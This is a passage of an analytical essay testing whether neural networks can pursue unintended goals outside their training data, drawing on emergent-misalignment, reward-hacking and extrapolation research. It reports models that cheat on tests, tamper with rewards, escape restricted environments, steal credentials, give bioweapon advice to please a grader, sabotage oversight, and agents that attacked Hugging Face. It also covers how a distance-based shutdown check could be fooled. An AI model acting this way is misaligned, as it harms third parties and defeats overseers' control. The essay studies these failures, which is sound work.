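In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it didn't require training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model responded to a user who needed money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers in the same areas had no such effect.

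Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader's score conveys much less information than a complete example answer, so the result suggested to them that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

### Looking for the feature responsible

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, whose middle layer is very wide but has only a few numbers active at once. Each number, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the network's representation and often has a recognizable meaning. The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and got 2.1 million features.

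They then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most. They added each feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. They kept the interventions weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

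Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate villains, because villains are more likely to give bad advice, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too. If so, the representation has the role that the compatibility argument gives it, since an abstract feature mediates between the question and the answer and shapes behaviour even on questions unlike those in fine-tuning.

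This is the closest available test of carry-over through a representation, and the interventions make it much stronger evidence than a correlation. But adding a direction to the activations is the same operation whatever the question. If fine-tuning worked in exactly that way, it could change the answer to a question whose representation was far from those of the training examples. So the result doesn't show whether the test questions lay among the training questions in representation space, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure this.

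A 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a shared direction by a simpler method. They subtracted a model's average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction induced misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment. Models fine-tuned on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

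This doesn't explain why a model would learn general misalignment when giving bad advice in one area is enough for a low loss. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if its training also penalizes changes in its other answers. Without the penalty it learns the general behaviour, which reaches a lower loss and is more stable and efficient. That fits Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that an aim with fewer restrictions may be simpler to learn. Experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted that narrow training would produce general misalignment.

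Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one shared direction. They compared directions from models of the openly available Olmo and Qwen families after fine-tuning on a wider range of data, including answers that expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
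| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets look like conversations, and much less similar when one of them looks like code. Li and colleagues also found that removing the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on medical advice made the model more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less misaligned, as expected.

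Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature did work on models trained on insecure code, so the two results may differ because the studies used different models or found directions in different ways. Wang and colleagues also noticed that insecure code led to an unusual mixture of misbehaviour. The experiments support the idea that aims carry over through internal features, but probably through several whose importance depends on the training data.

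### How close were the test questions to the training data?

Li and colleagues measured how close test questions were to the training prompts, which earlier experiments had left to inference. They ran 822 questions that people had put to chatbots through a model before any fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations in a middle layer at the end of each question, and measured the angle between these and the average activations for the training prompts. Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

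The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The spread of misalignment was therefore partly predictable from the original model's representations.

That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts single answers, because Li and colleagues put the questions into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores within each group, which smooths out individual differences. They also show results for the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers gave a similar pattern. For three of the four datasets, questions close to the training data were also more open-ended, which might itself make evil answers easier to give. That doesn't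 seem to explain the result with insecure code, where the closer questions weren't more open-ended.

Another possibility is that distant questions are simply hard to answer in an evil way. To examine this, Li and colleagues looked at models prompted to take on an evil persona, and found no relation between how distant a question was and how evil the answer was. But they had selected the 822 questions because a model with evil instructions gave evil answers to them, so this comparison may have had little chance of revealing a trend.

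A question can be fairly close to the average of the training prompts and still be outside their convex hull, so distance from the average doesn't tell us whether the model is interpolating. In the hidden layers that researchers have tested, most inputs are outside the hull. But the result shows that something about the new inputs' position matters. If fine-tuning had pushed every answer equally hard in the same direction, we would not expect such a strong relation with distance.

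Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, identified the main directions in which the activations for training prompts varied, and calculated how much of each test prompt's activation those directions captured. They also measured how fine-tuning changed the activations for both kinds of prompt. The more of a test prompt's activation the directions captured, the more its change resembled the change in the training prompts, at least when measured at the end of the prompt.

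This supports the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's response to new questions because the model represents them partly as it does the training questions. But overlap isn't interpolation either, because the directions define a flat space that extends without limit, just as the line through two points continues beyond both. A test prompt can therefore overlap completely with the training prompts and still be far from all of them.

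Both studies also found that the effect is uneven. Zhang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 for different questions. The model's activations for each question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the questions furthest from the training data produced less misalignment, as if fine-tuning had barely changed the answers to them. The model seems to fall back on what it learned earlier in these cases, whereas the objector expects a network far from its data to fail by producing arbitrary outputs.

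### Has anything carried over at all?

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training. Bad behaviour learned in pretraining would then resurface, and nothing about the narrow task would need to carry over. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer website. Even the best-rated answers caused some misalignment, though the worst-rated ones caused more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, although they concede that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

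Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation. The content of the narrow task also matters, even if some of the damage is general. Training on secure code or correct advice should erode safety training too, and Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the effect of secure code before they count a model as emergently misaligned. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests was about as susceptible to emergent misalignment as the ordinary one.

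The effect is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one training run but not in another. The researchers tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the model would do if somebody betrayed its trust. A model fine-tuned on secure code completed that sentence with ending the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code completed it with a plan to "track them down and confront them with a gun".

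Model size isn't the only factor. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on different data. The format of the training data may explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but kept their content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. For instance, bad medical advice had less effect when it was written as a Python function. If the models had learned a purely abstract lesson about bad advice, format should have mattered less.

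Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late. On average, models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last saved version that showed no significant misalignment. They conclude that stopping training early avoids misalignment. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that misalignment usually rose gradually as the training loss fell. The two findings may be compatible, since a gradual rise would go unnoticed until it was large enough to be statistically significant.

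Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to suppress almost all of a model's misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects evidence that such repairs can be incomplete. It cites an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common countermeasures lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but the remaining misbehaviour depended on cues in the prompt, some of them harmless. A disposition can therefore carry over to some contexts and stay hidden in others.

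According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it "remains contested" why such narrow data have such broad effects, and a single rate of misbehaviour hides what kind a model shows. This matters for goals because a model that gives reckless medical advice may get the same score as one whose answers express a desire for power, though only the second model's answers even mention having an aim.

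### From cheating on tests to seeking reward

Experiments on reward hacking come closer to goal pursuit. Reward hacking means getting a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained in ways that led them to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which outside researchers can't access.

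In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They made programming tasks vulnerable to three kinds of cheating. They gave some models instructions that described the cheats and prohibited their use. They trained others beforehand on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and research papers that described the cheats.

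All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described how. The researchers averaged several tests into an overall misalignment score, which was between 4.0% and 6.4% in the four runs with the most serious misbehaviour. Of the models that had learned from the invented documents, only the two Olmo models started cheating, and they scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. One test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase, and in one run the model failed it 65% of the time.

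Some of these increases are hard to attribute to cheating. The model in that run was not clearly more misaligned than a comparison model trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, because the comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. Two models became more misaligned from the invented documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers combined documents with instructions, the largest model learned to cheat but became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that although the models cheated consistently, how misaligned they became as a result varied.

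Wang and colleagues had found a similar limit. Their model that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. In both studies, the test situations differed from the coding tasks in subject and format. The results show how the models tended to act in particular scenarios. Neither group measured whether the new situations lay among the training examples in the model's representations.

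*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of something like a goal carrying over from training. The Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating, then tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks, some based on real incidents. The model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' simulated systems to get an answer key. In other tests it tampered with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so.

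In its written reasoning, the model expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks in the same simulations. When there was no clear grader and nothing to gain from misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

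This behaviour fits the behavioural definition of goal pursuit well. The model took long sequences of actions towards one kind of outcome, used different means in different settings, and stopped misbehaving when misbehaviour could no longer achieve that outcome. The misbehaviour depended on a grader, which limits how far the goal generalises. But that dependence also makes the behaviour look more like goal pursuit, because a model that had simply become malicious would have no reason to behave well when nobody was scoring it.

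It is less clear how far this happened outside the training distribution. The simulated attacks went beyond the cheating that Qi and colleagues describe from training, but the tests were like training in one important way, since both had a score to win. An objector can reasonably suspect that the model represented the two kinds of situation similarly. The attacks would then illustrate the compatibility argument, because the model would be applying familiar reward-seeking to unfamiliar targets. But this similarity is an inference, because Qi and colleagues report the model's behaviour and written reasoning, not the distance between its representations.

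### The Hugging Face incident

An incident outside the laboratory resembles these simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

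The agents pursued this aim competently for days and coordinated their work, so this was goal pursuit in the behavioural sense. Their motive is less certain, because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Nobody is known to have measured how far the agents' inputs lay from their training data. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, but its investigation did not cover them. The agents may therefore have been doing something quite new, or something close to what training had taught them.

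## Does the objection succeed if interpolation means staying close to training examples?

The objector's best repair is to define interpolation as staying close to training examples. On this reading, networks are reliable only near those examples and don't behave coherently far from them, so they can't pursue goals there. This definition doesn't depend on the convex hull, which fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that distance to the nearest training image predicts errors better than position relative to the hull.

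Premise 1 is now that networks are competent only within some distance of their training examples. Premise 2 is now that pursuing a goal in a situation unlike training means handling inputs beyond that distance.

### Local generalization and the training space

In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of the Keras software library, Chollet contrasts local generalization with what he calls extreme generalization, the human ability to adapt to radically new situations with little or no new data. Engineers can land a rocket on the moon in one or a few launches by working out the physics, whereas a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches because it has to see examples spread densely over the possible launch settings.

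He explains this by describing a network as a chain of continuous transformations, like the movements of someone uncrumpling a ball of paper, and says it can learn the right transformations only from a dense sample of inputs and outputs. He wrote that a network's outputs quickly stop making sense if new inputs differ "even slightly" from the training inputs, and that networks then break "in the most absurd ways". If that is right, a network in an unfamiliar situation produces nonsense and has no aim.

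The distance from the training data at which networks fail has grown since 2017. The Keras post claims, for example, that no amount of data would produce a network that could read a product description and write the code for it. Language models now write working programs from descriptions, including Howard's C compiler. An objector can reply that the training data now cover programming densely. That may be true, but then the region close to the data has become enormous, and the claim that networks fail outside it rules out much less than it used to.

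Gary Marcus's 1998 argument has a more precise mechanism. He said a new input is inside the "training space" if each of its features has a value that the same feature took somewhere in training, and outside it otherwise. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, and every number in training ends in 0, such as 1010 or 0110. A person who saw these examples would probably copy 1111 as 1111, but the network tends to output 1110.

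This happens because gradient descent changes the weight on an input in proportion to the input's value. The last digit is always 0 in training, so the weights leading from it never change. The weights leading to the last output do change, but every example pushes that output towards 0. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help with the last, because each output has its own weights. Marcus calls this localism.

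The mechanism explains why the network fails, but the failure is systematic. As long as the untrained weights start out small, the network still copies the first three digits of 1111 correctly and adds the 0 it learned to put at the end. Anyone who knew the training data could have predicted this. For the objection to succeed, networks would have to lose all coherence outside their training space, and this one doesn't.

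### Networks as weighted sums of training examples

The most ambitious theoretical support comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine compares a new input with each stored training example and adds up the examples' contributions, giving more weight to similar ones. Domingos proves that gradient descent with tiny steps turns any differentiable model into something close to this. The model's output for a new input x is

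y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here x₁ to xₘ are the training inputs and K measures similarity. Each a reflects how strongly the loss pushed the output for the corresponding training example, and b is the model's output for x before training.

Under the similarity measure K, two inputs are similar if the parameter changes that raise the model's output for one also raise it for the other. K is calculated from gradients. The gradient of the output at x lists how much the output would change if each parameter rose slightly. When the model takes a training step on example xᵢ, each parameter moves in proportion to its entry in the gradient at xᵢ. The output at x therefore changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, which we get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. K(x, xᵢ) is this dot product added up over training.

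Domingos concludes that networks essentially memorize their training examples, which he thinks helps explain why their performance can fall quickly as a new input moves away from the nearest example. An objector could add that a similarity-weighted sum of the examples can't give a sensible answer for an input that resembles none of them.

But this assumes that similarity fades with distance, which isn't always true. In the model y = wx, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the similarity between two inputs is proportional to their product. If w starts at 0 and the only training example maps 1 to 2, training ends at w = 2, and the example contributes 2 to the output at x = 1 and 200 to the output at x = 100. It has a hundred times as much influence on the distant input, and the answer there is correct if the true rule is doubling. With a bell-shaped similarity such as e^(−(x − xᵢ)²), its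 influence at x = 100 would be practically zero. Both models are weighted sums over training examples, so a model can be such a sum without being local.

Domingos noted that the weights a depend on the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine, and that his proof assumes infinitesimal training steps. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, later extended the formula to networks with several outputs and to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for classification networks trained with finite steps.

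Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, cover training on random batches of data and widely used methods such as Adam. Their formula gives the expected output, with an error proportional to the step size, and assumes smoother networks than many in use. The similarity between inputs is still not local. Guo and colleagues emphasize that it depends on how well gradients align, so distant inputs can count as similar and nearby ones as dissimilar.

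Courtois and colleagues also tested whether networks learn a general rule when a simple one exists. They trained a network to fill in shapes from their outlines. After 10,000 training images, its answers overlapped 99.8% with the correct ones, and it filled in some tricky new shapes perfectly. On a more complicated shape, the overlap fell to 51%.

In a one-dimensional version, the input was a row of 128 zeros and ones, and the network had to fill in the stretches between pairs of ones. A network designed for the task learned the correct rule from rows containing ten ones, and its error was about one in ten million on rows containing twenty. Slightly enlarging one of its components prevented it from learning the rule.

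Courtois and colleagues think this fragility supports Domingos's interpretation. The fragility is a good reason to doubt that a typical network has learned the general rule. But the purpose-built network also learned from examples by gradient descent, and it remained accurate well outside its training data. Whether a network is competent on an input therefore depends on the network's design as well as on how far the input is from the training data.

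### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes more directly what happens far from the data. Its theorem concerns a two-layer network f built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we move a distance t from the origin in any direction v, and then a further distance h in the same direction. As t grows, the change in output over the second step, f(tv + hv) − f(tv), approaches βh, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The network's output therefore approaches a straight line in every direction as we move away from the origin.

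The theorem assumes that training minimizes the squared error and that the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary networks of various depths and widths, whose outputs became almost perfectly linear immediately outside the training range. The theorem doesn't cover the attention and normalization steps in language models.

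For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Beyond 2 its graph is a straight line with slope 5, so it gives 44 at x = 10, where the square is 100, and 494 at x = 100, where the square is 10,000. If the task is to compute squares, the network fails badly outside its training range.

But suppose the output is how hard an agent pushes towards a target x metres ahead. At 100 metres the push is about 20 times too weak but still towards the target. The agent moves closer until it returns to the range where its pushes are accurate. It reaches the target despite very large errors because a linear continuation can push consistently in the right direction.

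The agent can also push consistently in the wrong direction. Suppose it had learned pushes of 3, 2 and 1 at distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres from the target, and extended that pattern in a straight line. The push would reach zero at 4 metres and turn negative after that, so the agent would move away from the target, pushing harder the further it went. Whether the agent still steers correctly therefore depends on how far it is from the training data, the slope at the edge of that data, and what the task requires beyond it.

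The results favour the objector on the many tasks that require a nonlinear function. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks generally fail to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training range. They prove that such networks learn linear functions everywhere if there is enough training data and it covers every direction from the origin, but errors can be much larger if some directions are missing. One of their examples is a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The coin-and-post agent has the same problem because the two objects are never apart in its training data.

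Xu and colleagues also studied networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. These networks could find shortest paths in larger graphs than those in training, as long as the designers had built in the right non-linear operation. The design extended the networks' competence, as it did for the purpose-built network of Courtois and colleagues.

### Tests on language models

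The best-known recent evidence that models are competent only close to their training examples comes from work on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to know exactly what the training data contained. The models transformed short strings of letters using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem combined two operations.

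| Relation of test problems to training | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| Combination with one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% |

The models also failed when strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can emerge from "memorized or interpolated patterns in the training data". They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

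The failures followed a pattern, however. Some models had learned every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that combination, they always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to the models following the most similar combination they had learned. Such a model would correctly turn APPLE into PPLEA, but would then replace the letters and answer CCYRN instead of PLEAP. It competently carries out a familiar procedure on a problem that calls for a different one, which resembles goal misgeneralization more than confusion. The models also adapted quickly when the fine-tuning data included a small share of the new problems, around 0.015%.

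Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem that limits a model's expected error on new problems. For a loss between 0 and B, the expected test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ plus a small sampling term, where Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The training and test problems in the new-combination experiment don't overlap, so Δ = 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which rules nothing out because the loss can't exceed B. Even a useful upper limit couldn't show that a model must fail on problems far from its training examples.

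*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports very different results on a similar task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, to apply operations such as reversing or rotating to strings of symbols. After training only on problems with three operations, the model solved 79% of problems with nine when it wrote out the steps, but only 5% when it didn't. In another test, they used one of the five operations only in single-step training problems. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation it was.

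The models in the two studies differ in many ways, but what they write at each step is probably one important factor. Liang and colleagues' model recorded the current string and the remaining operations, so each step looked much like a step from training. When the researchers removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. They also proved that the error on a whole problem is at most the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

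The model still did worse farther from its training data. It solved 99.3% of three-step problems but only 79% of nine-step ones. If errors had been independent and no more common in longer problems, it would have solved about 98% of the nine-step problems. But the objector assumed that a long series of good actions is very unlikely far from the training data. Here the model usually got all nine steps right, even though the whole problem was unlike anything in training and only the individual steps were close to something in it.

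Current models also score highly on tasks designed to be novel, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, which makes it harder to argue that they are competent only near their training examples.

### Must aims and competence fail together?

Even if systems are competent only close to their training examples, that isn't enough for the objection to succeed. The warnings are about systems that keep their skills but no longer pursue the intended aim. The objection therefore succeeds only if competence fails first, or at the same distance from the training examples, so that a system that loses the intended aim is no longer competent to pursue another. If the intended aim fails first, there is a range of distances at which the system competently pursues something its trainers didn't want.

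The objector therefore also needs the premise that aims and competence fail together. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online forum post, states this premise as the conjecture that an agent trained with an aligned loss function won't act intelligently in situations too far from its training for it to be aligned.

The post bases the conjecture on a passage by Paul Christiano. He argues that the worrying kind of harmful behaviour requires intelligence, and that gradient descent can make a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A network is therefore unlikely to contain a part that is skilled at sabotage but has never been active. This supports the objector, because it excludes complex plans that training never shaped. But Christiano adds that a harmful failure would have to use machinery that runs during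 training and behaves badly under different conditions. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a model using familiar skills for a different aim.

The post raises the same possibility. A network could have components that are very good at particular tasks, and a situation that is unfamiliar to the whole agent might still be familiar to those components. A soldier who defects to another army can keep all his fighting skills. One commenter agrees that any working machinery must already have been doing its job in training, but denies that it must therefore aim at the same goal elsewhere. Another suggests that a model's alignment and its abilities may depend on different abstractions, and that the ones needed for alignment are not guaranteed to last as long as the ones needed for its abilities.

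There is also reason to expect the intended aim to fail before the agent's skills do. Almost any varied training data will improve those skills, but only cases where two aims call for different actions can teach the agent which one its trainers want. If the coin-and-post agent practised walking on every kind of ground, it would be competent in more places, but its aim would be no more reliable.

Goal misgeneralization, as in the CoinRun agents, is a counterexample to the conjecture at moderate distances from the training examples. The conjecture may still hold at greater distances. For example, Shah and colleagues' agent got stuck when its view was upside down.

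The objector could therefore claim only that AI systems won't misbehave competently in very unfamiliar situations. This is plausible but gives limited reassurance, because people tend to stop using AI systems where they obviously fail. Most of what a system does in practice will then be close enough to its training examples for it to remain competent, and so it could competently pursue an unintended aim.

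### Which distance?

Closeness, like representation-space interpolation, also depends on the choice of space, because inputs can be far apart in one space and close together in another. Domingos mentions the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but are close in gradient space. In the model y = a sin(x), the gradient with respect to a is sin(x), which equals 1 at every peak, so gradient similarity doesn't distinguish the first peak from the thousandth.

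The objector therefore faces the same choice as before. Measuring distance between raw inputs makes premise 1 doubtful, while measuring it between representations or gradients makes premise 2 doubtful.

A commenter under the forum post proposes using distance from the training examples as a safety check. An autoencoder would try to compress whatever a robot perceives, and the robot would stop if the input compressed badly. If a factory robot opened an emergency exit, for example, the daylight and open sky would trigger a shutdown. Another commenter replies that a new machine with its own AI might look ordinary enough to compress well, even though the robot had never trained alongside another AI. An unfamiliar input might also compress well but to the wrong point, so that the robot treats it as something else.

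The objector could choose gradient space in advance, to avoid picking a convenient space afterwards. Guo and colleagues report that, in simple numerical experiments, gaps in the space spanned by a network's gradients can be used to diagnose failures to extrapolate. If this worked for large models, it might show where a model stops being competent, but the objector would still have to find out separately where it stops pursuing the intended aim.

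## Does it succeed if interpolation means blending trained behaviours?

If interpolation means blending, the objector claims that a network's output is always some mixture of behaviours it learned in training, whatever the input. The objector therefore no longer has to measure how far an input is from the training data. Howard used the word in this sense when describing Claude's C compiler.

Premise 1 is now that networks only produce mixtures of trained behaviours. Premise 2 is that no such mixture amounts to pursuing an aim that never appeared in training.

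### A store of programs

*How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, by Chollet, gives the most developed account of language models as blending trained behaviours. It starts from word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Adding the difference between "woman" and "man" thus works like a small function that turns male nouns into female ones. Chollet thinks that LLMs store millions of much more complicated functions, which he calls vector programs, and that a prompt retrieves one of them. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" picks out the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

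As one mental model among several, Chollet describes the whole store as "a continuous, interpolative kind of database". On this view, a slightly different prompt retrieves a slightly different program, and points between stored items can be useful too. Users can therefore get more out of the language model than training put in, though some of it will be wrong or meaningless.

The "Future of AI" chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* states the limit that matters to the objection: deep learning models can only use interpolative programs they memorized in training, and cannot create new ones on their own for substantially novel situations.

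In a strong version of this, every output is a weighted average of what the trained behaviours would do in the same situation. If all of those behaviours keep a car below 50 km/h, so does every average of them. If all of them move an agent to the left, no average moves it to the right. More generally, an average can't score higher on any weighted sum of the output's components than the highest-scoring behaviour does. This would be very reassuring, because an agent whose trained behaviours never move it towards some place would never walk there, even in situations nobody had tested.

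But this guarantee excludes only aims that no trained behaviour serves. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were repeating a trained behaviour, which counts as a blend with all the weight on one behaviour. Even if premise 1 were true, it would not exclude this kind of goal misgeneralization. A language model's pretraining text also describes many people pursuing bad ends, so premise 1 would not exclude those ends either.

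### The average of two safe acts

Suppose an obstacle stands at position 0, and half the demonstrators pass it at −1 and half at +1. We train a network to predict the position by minimizing the squared error. If it predicts p, its expected loss is

½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)² = p² + 1

This loss is lowest at p = 0, so the best prediction is to drive straight into the obstacle. Averaging preserves "below 50 km/h" because that is a cut-off on a single score, but averaging safe positions can give an unsafe one here because they are on both sides of the obstacle.

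Roboticists know this problem well from behaviour cloning, the standard way of training a network to imitate demonstrations. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle after 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. Standard behaviour cloning pushed the block forward into the obstacle. *ABC* (2022) combined demonstrations of an agent walking to two different corners, and behaviour cloning again produced the average action and earned no meaningful reward. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average of several valid actions typically isn't valid itself.

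A blend of acceptable acts can therefore be unacceptable. This doesn't do much to support the warnings about out-of-distribution goal pursuit, though, because a robot that hits an obstacle has lost its competence, as the objector predicted, and isn't pursuing a goal.

Many networks don't average in this way. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software around it picks a word. If half the training examples continue with "left" and half with "right", the model can give each a probability of one half, and the output is then one of those two words rather than something in between.

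Some robot policies achieve something similar by turning random noise into actions. Datres and colleagues show how continuity limits them. For example, suppose the noise u follows a standard normal distribution and the action is k × u, cut off at −1 and +1. If every action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle, the policy collides 38% of the time when k = 1, but only 4% when k = 10 and 0.4% when k = 100. A continuous policy must turn some noise values into the bad actions that lie between the good ones, but training can make that range of noise values very narrow. Datres and colleagues also found that standard robot simulation benchmarks contain few choices between separate good actions, so policies that average actions do well on them.

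Premise 1 is therefore false of language models' outputs and of many robot policies if it is a claim about averages. The objector should say instead that networks select and combine trained behaviours, which also fits Chollet's examples better. When a prompt asks for an explanation of how to sort a list in Python in the voice of a pirate, he describes the model as retrieving a piece of knowledge and then applying a style to it, which is a sequence of two operations rather than an average of them.

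### Familiar steps and unfamiliar courses of action

Suppose an office assistant learned in training to open confidential files and summarize them for staff, and to send emails to people outside the company. If it now opens a confidential file and emails it to an outsider, it is combining familiar steps into a sequence that never appeared in training. Even with three possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps, and training can include very few of them.

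An agent's own acts also change what it encounters next. Suppose an agent imitates a demonstrator and makes a mistake on a fraction e of steps, measured in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, if the loss on each step is at most 1, the agent's total loss over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by an amount of order e·T².

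For T = 100 and e = 0.001, we would expect 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes if no mistake led to another. But the limit on the extra cost is 0.001 × 100² = 10, a hundred times as much. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that one mistake may take the agent into situations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes.

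Some tasks reach this limit. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of a mistake on its first step and no chance of one later if it stays on the demonstrator's path. Over 100 steps, that averages 0.1% per step. If a wrong first step ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is 10% of 100, or 10. In a milder case, each mistake puts the agent on the wrong track until another mistake happens to put it back. A formula that Ross and colleagues cite for such a case gives about 4.7 mistakes.

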